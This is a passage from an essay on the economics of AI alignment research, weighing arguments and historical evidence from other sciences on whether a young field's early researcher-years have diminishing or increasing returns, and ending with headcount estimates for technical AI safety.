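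His opponent replied that such fields have already solved their central problems, and only small ones remain. The first participant answered that many people in deep learning had not recognised that their central problem was solved, and perhaps still haven't. Researchers may therefore be right to bet on methods that don't obviously suffice. A mechanical engineer who joined the discussion said that robotics as a whole looks like a long list of small improvements, but that in any five-year period one or two obstacles hold it back. Gearboxes were once the obstacle, then motor power and processor speed, and more recently batteries and machine vision. Early work on a part that isn't yet the obstacle shows little benefit until the other parts improve.

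The two main participants disagreed most about how much current methods need to achieve. The first thought that people might hand the remaining research to AI systems without a new paradigm, and that careful use of current strategies might reduce the risk of handing over to superintelligent AI to about 25% or lower. His opponent thought a safe handover would itself require solving the central problem, because people would have to recognise research that looks good but is wrong.

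*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* offers a way to describe this disagreement. It ranks possible worlds by which techniques would be enough to align the first transformative AI systems. Each level's techniques solve everything the previous level's do, and more. The post tentatively places big jumps in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. Early, easy work may be enough at level 3 but may leave most of the danger in place at level 8. Someone unsure of the level should weight the chance of each world by how much a researcher could achieve there. For example, a person who thinks a hard world is four times as likely as an easy one should still work on the easy one if a researcher-year does ten times as much good there.

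### A field may need concepts and measures first

The low-hanging-fruit argument depends on researchers recognising a solution when they find one, which they may not be able to do in a pre-paradigmatic field. In 1962 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that before a science has a paradigm, rival schools start from different foundations, and each writer has to justify the basic concepts again. Researchers collect facts without much idea which ones matter. His examples include the study of light before Newton and of electricity in the early eighteenth century. A paradigm provides model solutions that show newcomers which problems to work on, which methods are acceptable and what counts as success. Researchers can then take the foundations for granted and build on each other's results.

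On this account, progress follows an S-shaped curve. A simple example is

share of the total progress made = R² / (R² + 1,000²)

where R is cumulative effort in researcher-years. The first 100 researcher-years produce 1% of the eventual progress. The 100 after the first 500 produce 6.5%, because by then people have something to build on. The 100 after the first 2,000 produce only 1.5%, because the easier problems are running out. The marginal return peaks at about 580 researcher-years. Before that point, a field's small size makes an extra researcher's immediate output lower, contrary to what the usual argument from neglectedness implies.

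Early work is still useful under an S-curve, because the field cannot reach its 600th researcher-year without the earlier ones. If the work accumulates, an extra researcher-year adds the same amount of progress by a deadline whether it comes early or late, as under the logarithmic law. The main implication of the S-curve is that a field's early output is a poor guide to its prospects.

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, two AI safety researchers, argued in 2022 that a new problem in machine learning needs a good metric before anything else. Most machine learning research advances by raising scores on agreed tests. To define a test, researchers must reduce a vague problem to something manageable. The test then lets them compare very different methods and detect small improvements, which can add up. Hendrycks and Woodside were wary of tests that rely on human judges, because people are slow,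 expensive and inconsistent.

Hendrycks and Woodside's main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Few researchers cared about sorting pictures of cats, but a model's score on ImageNet turned out to predict how well it would do at many other visual tasks. Researchers competing for higher scores also developed several components that later text and speech models used. Hendrycks and Woodside call such a test a microcosm, a simplified problem that keeps the important features of the real one. They compare using one to testing a racing bicycle in a wind tunnel. They say some tests, such as simple grid-based games, leave out too much to be useful.

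Hendrycks and Woodside also argue that early technical results might not last, because machine learning goes through upheavals in which a new method makes most of the old ones irrelevant. In their view, this happened to language processing after BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and to computer vision after AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Someone who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented an algorithm that would still be useful in 2022, but could have built datasets or trained researchers, and both would have stayed useful. If Hendrycks and Woodside are right, how long early work keeps its value depends heavily on the kind of work.

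Hendrycks and Woodside's advice could also worsen the problem that Wentworth describes. A metric attracts people to whatever it measures, and a field can agree on a metric that leaves out the main danger. Wentworth thinks that alignment has partly formed a paradigm around the wrong problems. Hendrycks and Woodside would reply that people should design better metrics, because a problem that nobody can measure will attract little competent effort from machine-learning researchers. But some of the suggested dangers don't yet appear in any existing system, so tests for them have to rely on substitutes.

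Parts of AI safety may already be past this early stage. Lee Sharkey has said this about mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers. One way to test the claim would be to train AI systems on a branch's existing research and see whether they can do good new work in it. Success would suggest that the branch has standards clear enough to learn, but failure would be weaker evidence that it lacks them, because the systems might not be capable enough.

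### Some work has to happen in sequence

Counting effort in researcher-years makes sense only if researchers can divide the work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment non-profit, argued in *A note about differential technological development* that the most important alignment work cannot be divided.

He gives a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. Researchers can do 900 of those in parallel, in pieces that take one person five years each. The other 100 are four pieces that each take one person 25 years from start to finish. Forty people could finish in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest, and 4,000 people would take just as long.

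Such a field could look very successful early on. With 184 researchers, it would finish all 900 of the divisible researcher-years in the first five years, along with 20 of the other 100. That is 92% of the work, but the rest would take another 20 years. If AGI were 26 years away at the start, research that brought AGI forward by two years would leave too little time to finish, even if it also completed all the divisible work.

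Soares thinks the easiest work to divide is observing how AI systems behave, since many people can make observations at once. He thinks that finding the right concepts for understanding minds and goals takes much longer. In his view, Einstein had to spend years rethinking the foundations of his field to develop general relativity, as did Alexander Grothendieck to rebuild algebraic geometry. Soares also thinks that fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts. A new generation then learns enough from the flawed version to see what is wrong with it, and is young enough to replace it. If alignment needs three rounds of this, many talented people arriving five years before the deadline will be too late.

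In Soares's model, unlike under the logarithmic law, a fixed deadline can make an early researcher-year worth far more than a late one. If the deadline is 26 years away, a person who starts one of the 25-year pieces today makes an irreplaceable contribution, because someone who starts it in year ten cannot finish in time. The model therefore gives a strong reason to start early, even though it predicts that early researchers will have little to show for their work at first.

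A commenter on Soares's post doubted that every year of delay is equally valuable. The commenter thought the most important time is between people understanding the basic shape of the technology that will lead to AGI and the arrival of a strongly superintelligent system, and guessed that each doubling of that time might be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. If researchers cannot start the right theoretical work until they know roughly what they are dealing with, earlier years contribute less to that work than Soares's model implies. Soares expects the time left once they know this to be short, at most a handful of years, partly because competitors will discover the same things at about the same time.

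Better tools can also make sequential work easier to divide. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI trends, gives the example of engineers redesigning a robot factory. They have to identify, make and test improvements, probably several times, and adding staff cannot remove the time this takes. But an accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once. Epoch AI therefore treats a project's effective research effort as limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw effort or the "parallelization technology" for dividing the work and combining the results. It cites Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, as an example of such technology.

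It is less clear that a simulator or a team of agents could help people find the right concepts. That depends on why concepts take so long to find. If each independent group has a 4% chance of finding the key idea in any given year, one group will take 25 years on average, but the first of ten groups will find it after about three. Extra people help much less if each step has a minimum duration, for example if people can't find the next idea until students have grown up with the previous one. Soares's historical examples suggest that some ideas took years of concentrated thought, but they don't show how soon somebody else would have found them if many more people had been looking.

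### Growth may reduce quality and exploration

Woods and Ace wanted thousands more people to work on alignment. The top comment under their post argued that this could make the field less productive. The commenter wrote that a company with a difficult technical problem picks its best people and supports them well, rather than assigning 10,000 people to it. Many of the researchers most likely to make progress on alignment were already busy with newcomers, and top researchers often said in interviews that their intellectual environment had worsened as the field grew.

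The commenter also expected a large field to pursue substitutes for progress, and gave cognitive psychology as an example. In the commenter's view, its researchers worked so hard to get statistically significant results that the whole field produced less insight than Daniel Kahneman alone did when he was actively publishing. The commenter thought alignment would be especially vulnerable because it has nothing like the profits that eventually show whether a start-up is succeeding.

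Most surprisingly, the commenter claims that more people would explore fewer ideas. Most newcomers need mentors, structure and a community, so they have to fit in with the people already in the field. The commenter saw the same pressure in the response to COVID-19. Far more countries and scientists could have tried something new in 2020 than in any earlier pandemic, but governments largely adopted the same policies and rejected the same alternatives. The comparison is weak because governments can forbid experiments, while nobody has that power over alignment researchers. A few large funders can have a similar effect, though, by declining to pay for unusual work.

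Woods and Ace answered that they imagined the 10,000 people spread across hundreds of organisations, with some working alone, so that each person would deal with no more colleagues than before. They pointed out that cities produce more innovations than small towns, and that alignment had surprisingly few research agendas. They argued that more people would propose more agendas, raising the odds that one was right. But they agreed that the field could not yet make good use of 10,000 newcomers, and thought somebody should work out how it could.

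Woods and Ace also disagreed with the commenter about what had happened so far. The commenter thought that the number of promising new agendas had fallen over the previous five years, while the field grew. When another reader pointed to the many new research groups, the commenter replied that nearly all of them were pursuing agendas at least five years old. Woods and Ace suggested other explanations. The first people in a field may be unusually talented. Newcomers can join an existing agenda, whereas the founders had to invent one. A culture of modesty may have taught people to defer to experts. Researchers who had become pessimistic about the whole problem would find any new agenda unpromising. The first two explanations would reduce exploration per person as a field ages, even if growth itself did no harm.

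Growth can be worthwhile even if average quality falls. If a field grows from 150 people to 10,000 and average output per person falls by 90%, total output still rises nearly sevenfold. Total output would fall only if the average dropped by more than 98.5%, which would require the newcomers to achieve almost nothing and also get in the way of the original 150. The commenter believed something like this, but offered impressions and interviews as evidence, with no measure of output before and after growth. The alignment researcher Leo Gao has pointed out that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. A low average matters less if those few can keep working without interference.

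Wentworth, too, blames recruitment. Many of the field's newcomers have come from university clubs associated with effective altruism, and he thinks typical science and engineering students lack the skill to make progress on the hardest problems. He would recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, and would keep them in a mostly separate community so that they do not pick up the existing field's habits. The reviewer who disliked his post said he was wrong about the technical background of researchers in MATS, a large training programme for the field. If Wentworth is right, the hard part of alignment is even more neglected than headcounts suggest.

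### A problem may be neglected because it is hard

Neglectedness usually counts in a problem's favour. But if people tend to leave intractable problems alone, a small field is also a warning. Suppose someone starts by thinking that a problem is equally likely to be tractable or intractable, and that a field is twice as likely to stay small if its problem is intractable. For instance, 80% of fields with intractable problems might stay small, against 40% of fields with tractable ones. Bayes' rule then gives

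chance that the problem is tractable, given a small field = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3

So learning that the field is small should lower the person's estimate from one half to one third.

This is a modest penalty. If a small field would otherwise give a newcomer a hundredfold advantage over a large one, lowering the chance that the problem is tractable from a half to a third still leaves an advantage of about 67 times. To cancel the advantage, the chance would have to fall to 0.5%, which would require small fields to be about 200 times as likely when the problem is intractable as when it is tractable. The warning matters much more when the difference in size is small, or when other evidence already suggests the problem is hopeless.

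*Neglectedness is not enough* argues that people have forgotten why they wanted neglected problems, which was to find tractable ones. Anyone who takes up an intractable problem therefore needs a better reason than neglect. The post also asks why effective altruists show less interest in nuclear fusion, which is difficult but well funded. It argues that heavy investment in a difficult problem suggests many people expect a solution to be very valuable. A large field can thus be evidence of importance as well as a sign that the best opportunities are gone. How a field's size affects the value of an extra person depends on whether that evidence outweighs the diminishing returns.

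Knowing whether people tried a problem, and why they stopped, helps distinguish a hard problem from an overlooked one. If capable people worked on it for years with enough money and left because they got nowhere, the field's small size suggests that the problem is hard. If few people ever started, because the subject was unfashionable or offered no jobs, the field would have stayed small whether or not the problem was tractable. The two probabilities in the calculation are then about equal, so the estimate stays at one half. Neglected tropical diseases, a group of infections that mostly affect poor people, were overlooked because working on them brought little reward or attention. The United Nations left them out of its development goals in 2000 and included them in 2015, after a campaign drew attention to their neglect. Advocates also had to make the problem measurable before it could compete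 with better-known diseases.

Another sign is how researchers respond once a problem gains money and status. If it was merely unfashionable, new researchers should soon produce results that others can use. If it was intractable, they will either leave or drift towards easier problems with the same name. Growth in headcount doesn't distinguish these cases, because funders can fill a field with people even if nobody is making progress on the central problem.

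AI safety was a small field in 2015 and 2020 because there were few jobs in it and the general-purpose systems that researchers now experiment on did not exist. Its size was therefore weak evidence that the problem was intractable. There is stronger evidence of intractability for the particular problems that people like Wentworth's Alice try and abandon. Suppose each newcomer would have a 5% chance of finding a promising approach within a few months if one of these problems were tractable, and no chance otherwise. If 20 people try independently and all fail, the chance that the problem is tractable falls from 50% to 26%. If the newcomers were less well prepared and each had only a 1% chance, it falls only to 45%. The quality of the attempts therefore matters more than the number of people who gave up. If most recruits lack the skills for the hardest problems, as Wentworth believes, their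 failures are less discouraging.

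## How discovery has slowed or quickened in other sciences

The models in the last two sections give opposite predictions about whether a young field's first researcher-years achieve the most or the least. Older sciences have been through this stage, so their histories offer some evidence about which outcome is more common.

These histories are hard to interpret because most fields grow as they age. Output per researcher may fall because the easy discoveries are running out, or because the field has become too crowded for its members to follow one another's work. The low-hanging-fruit argument depends on the first explanation. If crowding is the cause, a field could stay productive as long as it stayed small.

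### Steady discoveries from growing resources

In *Scientific Progress* (1978), as Cotton-Barratt reports, Nicholas Rescher counted "first rate" discoveries and found that they arrived at a roughly constant rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. He based his logarithmic law on these two trends. If a science makes ten such discoveries every decade while its workforce doubles every decade, each decade's ten discoveries take twice as much work as the last ten. Cumulative effort also doubles each decade, so the science makes ten discoveries each time cumulative effort doubles, as the law requires.

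Cotton-Barratt similarly notes that the number of approved drugs in the United States has grown roughly linearly, even though resources have grown exponentially. He adds that the loss of easy discoveries may not be the only reason. Stricter testing rules, for example, would also raise the cost of each new drug.

Rescher's count depends on somebody deciding which discoveries are first-rate. If historians tend to pick about ten highlights per decade, the count will be steady whatever scientists achieved. Rescher also offered the explanation that the limits of instruments make further discoveries harder to reach. Cotton-Barratt thinks this explanation applies only in fairly restricted areas.

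### Young disciplines in the nineteenth century

The most direct evidence about young fields comes from *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (2001), in which Roland Wagner-Döbler tested Rescher's law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. He measured investment by the number of people contributing to each discipline and returns by the number of first-rate contributors. For physics he drew on an earlier study of the Catalogue of Scientific Papers. The catalogue lists journal articles, but he judged that too few authors wrote only books to affect the results.

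The logarithmic law fitted both disciplines except in their early phases, when a square-root law seemed to fit better. Returns therefore fell from the start, but more slowly than they did later. The table below compares the two laws using invented numbers. In the middle column, the number of first-rate contributors is always the square root of the total, while in the right-hand column, returns become logarithmic once the field has had 1,600 contributors.

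| Contributors so far | First-rate, square-root law throughout | First-rate, logarithmic law after 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 40 |
| 6,400 | 80 | 68 |
| 25,600 | 160 | 95 |

Even under the square-root law, returns per person fall a long way. The first 100 contributors include 10 first-rate ones, but the 4,800 who join after the first 1,600 include only 40, or fewer than one in a hundred. The two columns also stay fairly close until the field is several times as large as it was at the change, so members of a young field would find it hard to tell from their own records which law their field was following.

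Wagner-Döbler's result counts against the idea that every field starts slowly, because returns would have risen at first if progress had followed an S-curve. But by 1800 physicists could already build on Newton's mechanics, and mathematicians on two thousand years of proofs. Both fields had left Kuhn's pre-paradigmatic stage, so their early nineteenth-century record is weak evidence about fields still in it.

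Leaving out earlier work could also make logarithmic returns look like a square-root pattern. Suppose a discipline with logarithmic returns already has 1,000 contributors when the count begins. The next 100 raise the total by only 10%, and the 100 after that by about as much, so returns look almost constant for a while. A historian who counted from zero would see a gentle early curve and might wrongly conclude that returns weren't logarithmic in that period. Anyone who dates AI safety from its first organisations and ignores the computer science it inherited risks the same mistake.

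Cotton-Barratt doubts that the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress, because someone who makes five great discoveries counts the same as someone who makes one. Historians may also be more generous to a discipline's founders than to equally able people who came later. Wagner-Döbler confirmed that the number of contributors grows more slowly when the standard is higher, so a looser standard for founders could make the early curve look gentler than the later one.

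Three of Wagner-Döbler's other findings also bear on alignment. The ratio of new first-rate contributors to new investment fluctuated strongly, which he took as a sign that science moves in cycles. A few good or bad years in a young field may therefore be part of a cycle and little evidence of how hard its problems are. Mathematics followed the same law as physics, although mathematicians need few instruments, so the limits of instruments cannot be the only reason returns fall. When he looked at new formulas, theorems and axioms instead of first-rate contributors, he found constant or even increasing returns. Mathematicians could apparently keep producing theorems at the old rate or faster while major contributors became rarer.

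This last result is a reason for caution about measuring AI safety by its output of papers or techniques. The square-root finding covers two disciplines in one century and relies on an uncertain measure, but it is still the best available reason to expect a young field's returns to fall gradually. If they do, a small field would progress more slowly than a large one, as the earlier comparison of the two laws showed.

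### Large asteroids before small ones

In *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (2009), Samuel Arbesman studied three kinds of discovery that are easy to count: mammal species, chemical elements and minor planets, most of which are asteroids. He used size to measure how easy each discovery had been, because large animals and asteroids are easier to find than small ones. For elements he reversed the measure, because heavier elements tend to be rare or unstable.

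He then took the average size of the discoveries made in each year and fitted a curve to it. In all three fields, ease fell exponentially:

| Field | Period | Fall in ease per year | Time for ease to halve | Variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets | 1802–2008 | 2.5% | 28 years | 93% |
| Mammal species | 1760–2003 | 2.6% | 27 years | 31% |
| Chemical elements | 1669–2006 | 0.7% | 93 years | 35% |

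The halving times follow from his decay rates. The fit is good for minor planets but loose for the other two.

The ease of discovery fell at almost the same rate for mammals and minor planets, but zoologists described a steady 250 or so new mammals per decade, while the total number of known minor planets grew almost exponentially. Arbesman explains this difference by treating the pace of discovery as ease multiplied by scientific output, which depends on effort and instruments. Discovery speeds up when output grows faster than ease falls. Chemists found about four elements per decade because their growing output roughly made up for the increasing difficulty.

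The study supports the premise that researchers find easier things first. It does not show how fast returns fall with effort, because its decay rates are per calendar year, and many more people were looking for asteroids in 2000 than in 1810. Size is also only a rough guide to how easy something is to find, since a large mammal in a remote forest may be harder to find than a mouse in a European field.

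Unlike most research, these fields also have a fixed list of things to find. Arbesman's extreme example is the major organs of the human body, which anatomists finished listing in 1880, when Ivar Sandström identified the parathyroid glands. Alignment researchers have no such list and, unlike an astronomer who spots a small asteroid, cannot always tell when they have found something.

### The rising cost of progress

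In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) used a common model of long-run growth, in which growth equals the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Across industries, products and individual firms, they found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply.

Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components that engineers can fit on a computer chip. Companies have kept up this rate, but doing so takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which means that productivity per researcher has fallen by the same factor. According to *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), research productivity in the American economy as a whole is estimated to halve every 13 years, so the country would have to double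 its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

It would be a mistake to apply the 13-year halving time to AI safety. Under the logarithmic law, a field whose workforce grows exponentially progresses at a constant pace, so output per researcher halves whenever the workforce doubles. The halving time then reflects how quickly the field recruited people. If a small field doubled its workforce every three years, its output per researcher would also halve every three years, even if its problems were no harder than those of a slower-growing field.

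There is also a dispute about what counts as constant productivity. *Should-Read*, a short comment published by the economic research organisation Equitable Growth, grants that ideas are becoming harder to find as Bloom and colleagues define it, but questions that benchmark. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentage growth. If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years for forty years, it rises about a millionfold, and each doubling adds twice as many components as the one before. With 18 times as many researchers by the end, the number of components added per researcher rises about 58,000-fold, while percentage growth per researcher falls by 94%.

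Both calculations are correct, and the better unit depends on what people want from the research. The same choice arises in AI safety. Suppose researchers halve a model's rate of dangerous mistakes three times, from 8% of tasks to 4%, 2% and 1%, with the same effort each time. In percentage points, the gains shrink from 4 to 2 to 1. But if a single mistake would be disastrous, the better measure is the model's chance of making none. Over 50 tasks, that chance rises from 2% to 13%, 36% and 61%, so the last two halvings each raise it by about twice as much as the first.

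People also disagree about why productivity falls. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* gives one explanation, the economist Benjamin Jones's "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, each new researcher has more to learn before contributing anything, even if plenty of good ideas remain. If this explanation is right, alignment has an advantage for as long as newcomers can master its literature quickly, whether or not it contains easy problems.

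Falling productivity is also different from a halt in progress. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024), a philosophical analysis whose main example is foundational physics, uses "stagnation" only for programmes that have in effect stopped progressing, not for the slow decline that Bloom and colleagues describe. Wentworth's criticism of alignment research is closer to a charge of stagnation, so evidence that most sciences slow down gradually does not address it.

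### Life expectancy and weather forecasts

The physicist Claudius Gros looked for progress that people could measure without counting papers or judging discoveries. His first example was record female life expectancy, the highest national figure in a given year. In *Pushing the complexity barrier* (2012), he found that it had risen almost linearly for some 170 years, by about 2.4 years per decade. Spending on medicine and healthcare grew roughly exponentially over at least the last half-century. He concluded that life expectancy rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it.

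Early gains in life expectancy came from simple hygiene, and later ones from immunology and antibiotics. Recent gains have required huge investments in drugs and medical technology. People seem to have taken the easy opportunities first. But much healthcare spending pays for treatment and comfort instead of research, and better food and housing also lengthen lives, so comparing spending with life expectancy cannot show how much an extra year of medical research would have added.

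Gros compared the accuracy of the German weather service's forecasts with the growth of computing power, which had doubled about every 18 months. The error in one-day forecasts halved roughly every 10 years, and the error in seven-day forecasts roughly every 40 years. At those rates, halving the one-day error took about a hundredfold increase in computing power, and halving the seven-day error would take about a hundred-millionfold increase. These figures overstate what computing power achieved by itself, because forecasters also improved their models and collected better data over the same period. Computing power also got cheaper, so the cost of forecasting rose far less steeply than the computing power it used.

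Progress on an easy version of a problem can be misleading, as the forecasting figures show. The one-day and seven-day forecasts benefited from the same growth in computing power, but the seven-day forecast improved at a quarter of the speed. Useful forecasts two or three weeks ahead may be practically impossible, because small errors in a chaotic system keep growing. Leike similarly warns that aligning readable, present-day models is an easy version of alignment. Work on the easy version can still help with the harder one, as it did in forecasting, but the rate of progress on the easy version is a poor guide to how fast the harder one will advance.

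Gros concluded that funders should generally prefer many small or medium-sized projects to a few large ones. If each project has diminishing returns, splitting the money among more projects raises total output. This assumes that the projects address different problems, because ten small teams working on the same easy problem would mostly repeat one another's discoveries. A survey of German research groups in three fields, *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014), also found increasing returns over some ranges of group size, and concluded that some groups would benefit from growing. Small teams may therefore work inefficiently even in a field with diminishing returns overall.

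### Crowded fields

A few studies look at the size of a field separately from its age. The largest, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021), analysed about 90 million papers published in 241 subjects between 1960 and 2014, and 1.8 billion citations. It measured a subject's size by the number of papers published in it each year.

They expected large fields to have trouble absorbing new ideas, for two reasons. Readers who cannot keep up judge new work by its connection to papers they already know, so authors learn to present their ideas as extensions of famous ones. New ideas also compete for attention, and if they arrive too quickly, none has time to spread through the field.

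The citation data matched these expectations. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%. Across all subjects, the list of the 50 most-cited papers changed much less from year to year in large fields than in small ones. New papers in large fields were also less likely to disrupt earlier work. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the papers it built on.

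| Papers per year | Share that are disruptive | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The percentages are the study's estimates for fields of each size, and the last column shows each percentage multiplied by the number of papers. A paper in one of the largest fields is far less likely to be highly disruptive, but these fields still produce the most such papers. Growing from 1,000 papers to 10,000 roughly quadruples the number of highly disruptive papers, while growing from 10,000 to 100,000 raises it by only two-thirds. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the marginal return falls steeply as a field grows, so a very large field gains little from growing further.

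A field's size and age are difficult to separate, even in a large dataset. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compared how size and age affect the year-to-year change in a field's list of top papers. Publishing ten times as many papers stabilised the list about as much as 15 years of ageing did. They also found that experienced researchers cited the most famous papers more often as their field grew, so the change was not confined to newcomers trained in a crowded field. But they could not rule out that small fields try many directions, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it. In that case, both the growth and the stable list would be signs of success.

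Citations may also be a poor guide to progress. A 1976 paper that describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans acknowledge that hardly anyone would call the field stagnant over that time. Biologists cite the paper because they use the method, and a good standard method can help a field discover new things.

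### Papers and authors in new fields

Luís Bettencourt, a physicist who studies complex systems, and David Kaiser, a historian of physics, looked at fields near their beginnings. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, collected papers from six new fields, including cosmology, prion research and avian influenza. They modelled the spread of a scientific idea like the spread of a disease, with a delay between exposure and first publication while people train. They also compared each year's new papers with the number of new authors who joined that year:

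new papers = C × (new authors)^α

C is a constant that differs between fields. If α is above 1, papers per new author rise as more people join. Doubling the number of new authors multiplies the number of new papers by 2.3 if α is 1.2, but by only 1.7 if α is 0.8. The data included both kinds of field, and some fields switched from one kind to the other after a breakthrough or a major change in funding.

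So some young fields have increasing returns, at least in papers. This supports Woods and Ace's hope that alignment could use many more people, and weakens the claim that returns in a young field always fall from the start. But the formula leaves out researchers who joined in earlier years and are still publishing. If their numbers grow, papers per new author can rise without anyone becoming more productive. Growing fields may also attract people who split their results into shorter papers.

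One of the fields shows that the number of papers may be a poor measure of knowledge, because a field can keep publishing long after the evidence has begun to turn against its main idea. In the 1980s and 1990s, two theories competed to explain the large-scale structure of the universe: cosmic inflation, a very rapid early expansion, and cosmic strings, hypothetical defects left over from the early universe. About 15% of authors who worked on either theory had published on both. By the 2000s, observations favoured inflation, and fewer new authors took up cosmic strings. Yet Bettencourt and colleagues observed that the cosmic-string field was still expanding fast, with hundreds of new papers and authors every year.

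### Fields that quickened later

Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, had little agreement on methods for a long early period. They mostly used hand-written grammars from the 1950s to the 1970s, turned to statistics in the 1990s and later adopted deep learning. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) tested whether the field had moved towards what the sociologist Randall Collins called "rapid discovery science", in which researchers agree on methods and build quickly on each other's results.

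The study classified citations by their purpose. If researchers agree on a problem and how to approach it, they should spend less effort defending their work against alternatives, and more of them should use the same few papers for methods and comparisons. Consensus increased significantly on these measures. The study attributes the change to shared performance tests and to statistical methods borrowed from electrical engineering. This fits Hendrycks and Woodside's advice that a new problem in machine learning needs a good metric first.

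The language models that the field went on to produce are better evidence that its progress sped up than greater consensus is, since a field can also agree on a dead end. But this history is told in calendar years, and few people may have worked on the subject in its early decades. If so, the slow period may have taken only a modest number of researcher-years, and a larger field could have got through it sooner. It is also unclear how much the early grammar-based work contributed to the later success. Some of it may have been mistakes that a field has to make before it finds a better approach.

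Asteroid hunting also sped up, but for a different reason. Astronomers' instruments and effort improved faster than the remaining asteroids became harder to find. They had always known what they were looking for, so they did not need new concepts. Rapid progress late in a field's history therefore does not mean that the field began in a pre-paradigmatic stage or that its founders were confused.

Co-authorship can help show when a field has come together. In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) studied nine fields, and in each they linked every pair of authors who had written a paper together. The authors at first formed many small, separate groups, which later joined into one network that included nearly everyone. Bettencourt and Kaiser think this happens once enough people share the research questions, concepts and methods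 that let them work together.

The number of authors at this point was 114 for cosmic inflation, 171 for quantum computing, 915 for string theory and 6,285 for sustainability science. It was only 18 for avian influenza, where papers tend to have many authors. Nobody can therefore tell from headcount alone whether alignment has passed this point, but researchers could apply the same test to its papers. A connected network would show that people were working together, but not that they were working on the right problem.

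### The fields that are missing

Nearly all these studies cover fields that were successful enough for someone to study. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, followed eight fields "from their inception to maturity", which leaves out most fields that never matured. All six fields in the 2008 study had recently had a discovery, a breakthrough or a surge of interest. A study that starts at a field's breakthrough will miss any long, fruitless period before it.

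Studying only the fields that survived can make early research look much more productive than it is. Suppose people start 100 new fields, and each receives 1,000 researcher-years. Twenty of them produce 10 important results each, and the other 80 produce none and disappear. A historian who studies the 20 survivors will find 10 results per 1,000 researcher-years, but someone deciding whether to join a new field without knowing its prospects should expect only 2.

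Some successful fields may be missing too. If a small group solves a problem within a few years, its members move on, and the subject may never get a journal or a name. Omitting such cases would make early work look less productive than it is. They are probably rare among problems as large as alignment, but they could be common among the smaller problems inside it.

Cold fusion is one of the few failed fields in this research. In 1989 two chemists claimed to have produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, and most physicists soon rejected the claim. Bettencourt and Kaiser report that in their earlier work, virtually every field had more co-authorship links per author as it grew, and only in cold fusion did the number stay about the same. A single case cannot show that failing fields generally follow this pattern, but it suggests that some warning signs appear in a field's own records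 before scientists settle the question.

### How alignment compares

Alignment has most in common with natural language processing. Both fields study software, so researchers can run experiments quickly and share their tests and code. Alignment researchers can also borrow methods from the rest of machine learning, much as language researchers borrowed statistics from electrical engineering. The comparison gives reason to expect faster progress once researchers agree on good tests, but less reason to expect much before then.

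Alignment also resembles asteroid hunting in that its tools keep improving. More capable models can write code, run experiments and serve as better subjects for study. But they may also be harder to align, whereas better telescopes did not make the remaining asteroids any smaller. None of the other fields described here has tools that change the problem in this way, so their rates of progress are a poor basis for forecasting progress in alignment.

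Findings about crowding are also hard to apply to alignment research. Alignment is a small field, and in Chu and Evans's data smaller fields tend to have more disruptive papers and a less settled canon. But many alignment researchers publish alongside other machine-learning researchers, and artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in that dataset. Those who follow the wider literature have to keep up with a very large field, even if few people work on their own problem. Those who mostly read one another's work would avoid some of this pressure but might miss methods that others have already developed.

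## How much work AI safety has had and how much it may need

The low-hanging-fruit argument assumes that AI safety is still at an early stage. Whether it is depends on how much work people have done and how much the whole problem will take. Estimates of the work done so far differ by a factor of about twenty, mainly because people disagree about who belongs to the field, and estimates of the work needed differ by a factor of more than two hundred.

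### Counting people

Woods and Ace's count of technical researchers rose thirtyfold in ten years, from about five around 2012 to 150 in 2022, which means growth of about 40% a year. If growth was steady, cumulative effort over the decade is the rise in headcount divided by the continuous growth rate, ln(30)/10, or 0.34:

R = (150 − 5) / 0.34 ≈ 430 researcher-years

A company with 430 researchers would do as much work in a single year.

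The most detailed recent headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. In September 2025, McAleese listed 67 active organisations in technical AI safety with the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff, an average of nine each. The largest technical groups on his list were at the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 people, and Anthropic, with 40. He counted another 500 or so staff in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy.

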